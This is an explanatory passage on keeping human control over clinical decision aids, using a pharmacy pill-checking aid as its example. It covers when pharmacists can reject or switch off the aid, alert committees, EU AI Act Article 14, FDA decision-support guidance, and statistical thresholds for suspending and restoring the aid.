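User control works only if rejecting advice is a real option. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object to software that moves on automatically when the user accepts a finding but demands a justification for disagreeing. Under time pressure, people will accept the finding because it is easier. Asking for reasons only when people disagree also does nothing about false confirmation, in which the user and the aid make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that this affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

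This objection also applies to requiring a pharmacist to open the bottle before she overrides a red cross, because that makes rejecting the advice slower than accepting it. But this rule is easier to defend than requiring a written reason, because she learns something by looking inside.

A pharmacy could make the burden more equal by asking her to open some approved bottles too. In the earlier example, the pharmacy fills 300 bottles a day, and the aid raises about seven red crosses a day and misses one misfilled bottle every 22 days. If she also opened seven randomly chosen approved bottles a day, she would find one of the aid's misses about every two and a half years. Random checks might keep her in the habit of looking, but she would learn almost nothing from them about how often the aid misses a misfilled bottle.

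This compromise doesn't help when the aid is broken. If half of its answers are wrong, rejecting them one by one wastes the pharmacist's time, and she will probably stop reading them.

### Switching off for a limited time

A pharmacy could instead let the pharmacist switch the aid off until the end of her shift, provided that she gives a reason. The time limit would prevent the aid from staying off permanently. If the pharmacist with a 1 in 100 chance of switching off each day had an aid that restarted every morning, it would be off on one day in 100 instead of five days in six.

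Whether it is sensible to switch the aid off for half a day depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose the pharmacy fills 150 bottles in that time, 1% of them wrongly. Suppose also that the pharmacist, working without the aid, misses 10% of misfilled bottles, and that her misses are unrelated to the aid's. The table compares an aid that is right on 98.5% of bottles with a broken one that is right on half.

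| | Working aid | Broken aid |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms avoided by switching off** | 2 | 74 |
| **Extra misfilled bottles that reach patients** | 1 in 7 half-days | 1 in 13 half-days |
| **False alarms per extra misfill caught if left on** | 15 | 990 |

Switching off the working aid would save her about two minutes and let through an extra misfilled bottle one time in seven, while switching off the broken aid would save her more than an hour. The broken aid would still catch some misfills if she investigated every alarm, but she is unlikely to investigate all 74. The switch is therefore useful if she can tell a broken aid from a working one that has just annoyed her.

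Asking users to give a reason for switching the aid off might help, but experience with alerts suggests that people will choose any answer to get past a prompt. A more useful form would ask for something others can check, such as the numbers of the bottles the aid got wrong. If a pharmacist can list four bottles from the last half-hour, the aid is probably faulty. A pharmacist who can list only one may reconsider switching it off.

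Omeljančiuk and colleagues' objection to one-sided justification is weaker for switching an aid off than for rejecting a recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation affects one patient, whom the pharmacist has considered, while switching the aid off affects everyone who comes in that afternoon, so it seems fair to ask for more justification. But managers would have to use the pharmacists' reasons to repair the aid. If they used them to rank staff, pharmacists would leave a broken aid on and ignore it.

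### Leaving whole classes of warnings to a committee

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health data, has published a one-page guidance sheet on drug alerts. *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends that a working group decide which alerts to delete, edit or add. The group should have representatives of everyone affected, including prescribers, nurses and pharmacists. It should also keep reviewing alerts that staff often override, and consider removing them or making them less prominent.

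The sheet also names some alerts that hospitals could do without:

- duplicate warnings for drugs that patients take only when they need them
- duplicate warnings for several drugs of one class, such as laxatives or vitamins
- interaction warnings for drugs that belong to the same standard set of orders
- interaction warnings for anything less than a severe risk.

Unlike a single user, a committee can compare departments, look up what happened to patients after an override and ask the supplier for a correction. Its decisions apply to patients on every shift, whoever is working.

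The drawbacks are delay and disagreement. The Rotterdam study suggests that a committee that waits for unanimity may never remove anything, and that a single list can't suit every specialty. Committee members who aren't interrupted by the alerts may be too ready to keep them, which is a good reason to include people who are, as AMIA insists.

Removing an alert because staff often override it is also risky, as the allergy alerts showed. AMIA's sheet recommends reviewing frequently overridden alerts, not removing them automatically. It separately suggests looking for interactions where the combination is clinically appropriate, such as aspirin with a beta-blocker in heart disease. The second test is better because it is based on the patient's treatment rather than staff habits.

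A temporary switch and a committee can work together. A pharmacist can turn off an aid that broke this morning, while the committee decides whether it should still warn about white round tablets next year.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the legal provision closest to an off switch. The provision applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices, but a pill checker would qualify on that basis only if EU law treated it as a medical device and required an outside assessment.

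The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

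Article 14 sets a requirement for the product and does not entitle every user to a stop button. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and only to people who have been given the job of oversight. As Omeljančiuk and colleagues explain, Article 26(2) of the Act leaves it to the organisation using the system to give that job to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. A pharmacy chain could choose the pharmacist at the counter or a manager.

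Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a workplace can penalize people for using a control that the software gives them. An override may take time or lead to extra tests, and a clinician who has to justify the delay or the tests may decide to follow the system's advice.

The requirement for a safe state is less clear for advisory software than for a pump, where stopping has an obvious physical result. When a pill checker stops, bottles can still leave the pharmacy with one fewer check. The pharmacy would have to decide in advance what replaces the aid, such as a second person who checks blood thinners.

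Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the starting date for them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

| High-risk AI in a medical device | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| **New type, first sold from 2 August 2028** | From the start |
| **Type already sold before that date** | Only after a significant change to its design |
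| **Already sold, and intended for public authorities** | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The middle row could matter for years because it covers the type and model rather than the individual copy. A company that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can go on selling the same unchanged model afterwards. A private pharmacy could therefore install such an aid in 2029 without a guarantee that it meets Article 14. To be sure of a stop button, the pharmacy would have to require one in the contract.

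The requirements may also change before they start. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14, because the rules for medical devices already give equal protection. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that a separate proposal of December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The EU's governments and Parliament rejected that change when they agreed the 2026 amendment, and another firm, Gleiss Lutz, concludes that it won't happen. But the wider reform of device law is still under discussion. A Parliament committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

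### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the main legal question is whether decision support software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains four conditions that software for health professionals must meet to fall outside that definition:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors.
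- It works with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision or makes recommendations about it, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results. The professional can then judge whether the patients in those tests resemble their own. FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or corrupted information about the current patient.

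FDA says software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A program that predicts a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours is therefore a device, and by the same reasoning a sepsis alert probably is too. FDA lists drug-interaction alerts as software that can fall outside the device definition. A pill checker might be a device, because FDA counts images "acquired for a medical purpose" as medical images, and a photograph taken to check a patient's tablets could be one.

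Failing a condition doesn't make software illegal, but it brings the software under FDA's oversight of devices. The independent review condition protects a pharmacist's ability to disagree for good reasons, but doesn't guarantee her an off switch. She might be able to see the reference photograph, the test results and the reason for every red cross, and still have no way to close the panel.

Neither the AI Act's Article 14 nor FDA's guidance gives an individual user a right to switch an aid off. Article 14 comes closer because it requires a way to stop the system, but the employer chooses who controls it. FDA's guidance isn't binding and states that it "does not establish any rights for any person". In practice, whether our pharmacist has a switch will depend on which software her employer buys and how the employer sets it up.

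### Testing, reporting and monitoring

An employer that does not let staff switch an aid off takes on the job of noticing when it should be off. The employer can begin by testing the aid locally before anyone relies on it. Funer and Wiesing say that clinicians can make sensible use of a tool's advice only after the tool has been reliably evaluated. The evaluation should be local because results can vary widely between hospitals, as they did for the original Epic sepsis model. A local test of a pill checker would use the pharmacy's own bottles, camera and lighting.

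Staff then need to know what the tests found. For image-analysis tools, Omeljančiuk and colleagues want clinicians to know at least how well the tool performed in validation, how it is known to fail and whose data the developers trained it on. A list of the tablets that an aid confuses would help a pharmacist more than a general warning that it sometimes makes mistakes. A general explanation of why it errs might only make her rely on it more, as happened in the soldier experiments.

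People who notice an error need somewhere to report it. AMIA recommends a system through which staff can report unnecessary alerts and get a reply. A pharmacist whose reports go unanswered has little reason to send more. Such a system collects only false alarms, so a pharmacy also needs to record the misfilled bottles that patients bring back and look up what the aid had advised about each one.

AMIA also recommends tracking override rates. A high rate is ambiguous, as the hospital records show, but a sudden change is easier to interpret. If pharmacists who usually override four warnings a day override 30 in one day, someone should check the camera. Managers who track individuals have to be more careful. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want institutions to protect clinicians who depart from advice for good reasons from audit pressure and penalties. At Penda, for example, penalizing every unresolved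 red alert would have punished many sound decisions.

### When to suspend an aid and when to bring it back

A pharmacy can set its criteria for suspending the aid in advance, so that nobody has to decide while angry about an error. The thresholds below are examples for the pharmacy with 300 bottles a day, and they assume that the aid's errors are independent.

Suppose the pharmacy divides the day's bottles into blocks of 20 and suspends the aid after four false alarms in one block. A working aid, which wrongly rejects 1.5% of correct bottles, would reach that limit by chance about once a year. A broken aid that wrongly rejects half of them would almost certainly reach it in the first block. The pharmacist at the counter could apply this rule herself, without waiting for a committee, but she could not suspend the aid over a single false alarm.

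To detect an aid that has started to approve everything, which false alarms can't reveal, the pharmacy could use the test bottles that pharmacists suggested in the Michigan focus groups. If staff put one deliberately misfilled bottle through the aid each morning, an aid that approves everything will fail on the first day. An aid that misses 1.5% of misfills would fail twice in the same week only about once in four years, so two failures in a week would be a reasonable limit. Staff would have to make sure that no test bottle reached a patient.

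A serious miss may justify suspending the aid even if it has stayed within these limits. If the pharmacy has dispensed the wrong drug and nobody knows why the aid approved it, the next bottle of the same tablets carries the same risk. The pharmacy could suspend the aid for those tablets while it investigates, or check them twice.

The pharmacy also needs a rule for switching the aid back on. If the aid had to get 100 test bottles right in a row, one that is right 98.5% of the time would pass only 22% of the time. If the pharmacy allowed up to four mistakes, the same aid would pass 98% of the time, and one that was wrong on a tenth of bottles would pass only about 2% of the time. The test should include the kind of bottle that caused the suspension, because an aid could get 96 capsules right and still confuse the same two white tablets. If those tablets are the only problem, the pharmacy can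 use the aid for everything else.
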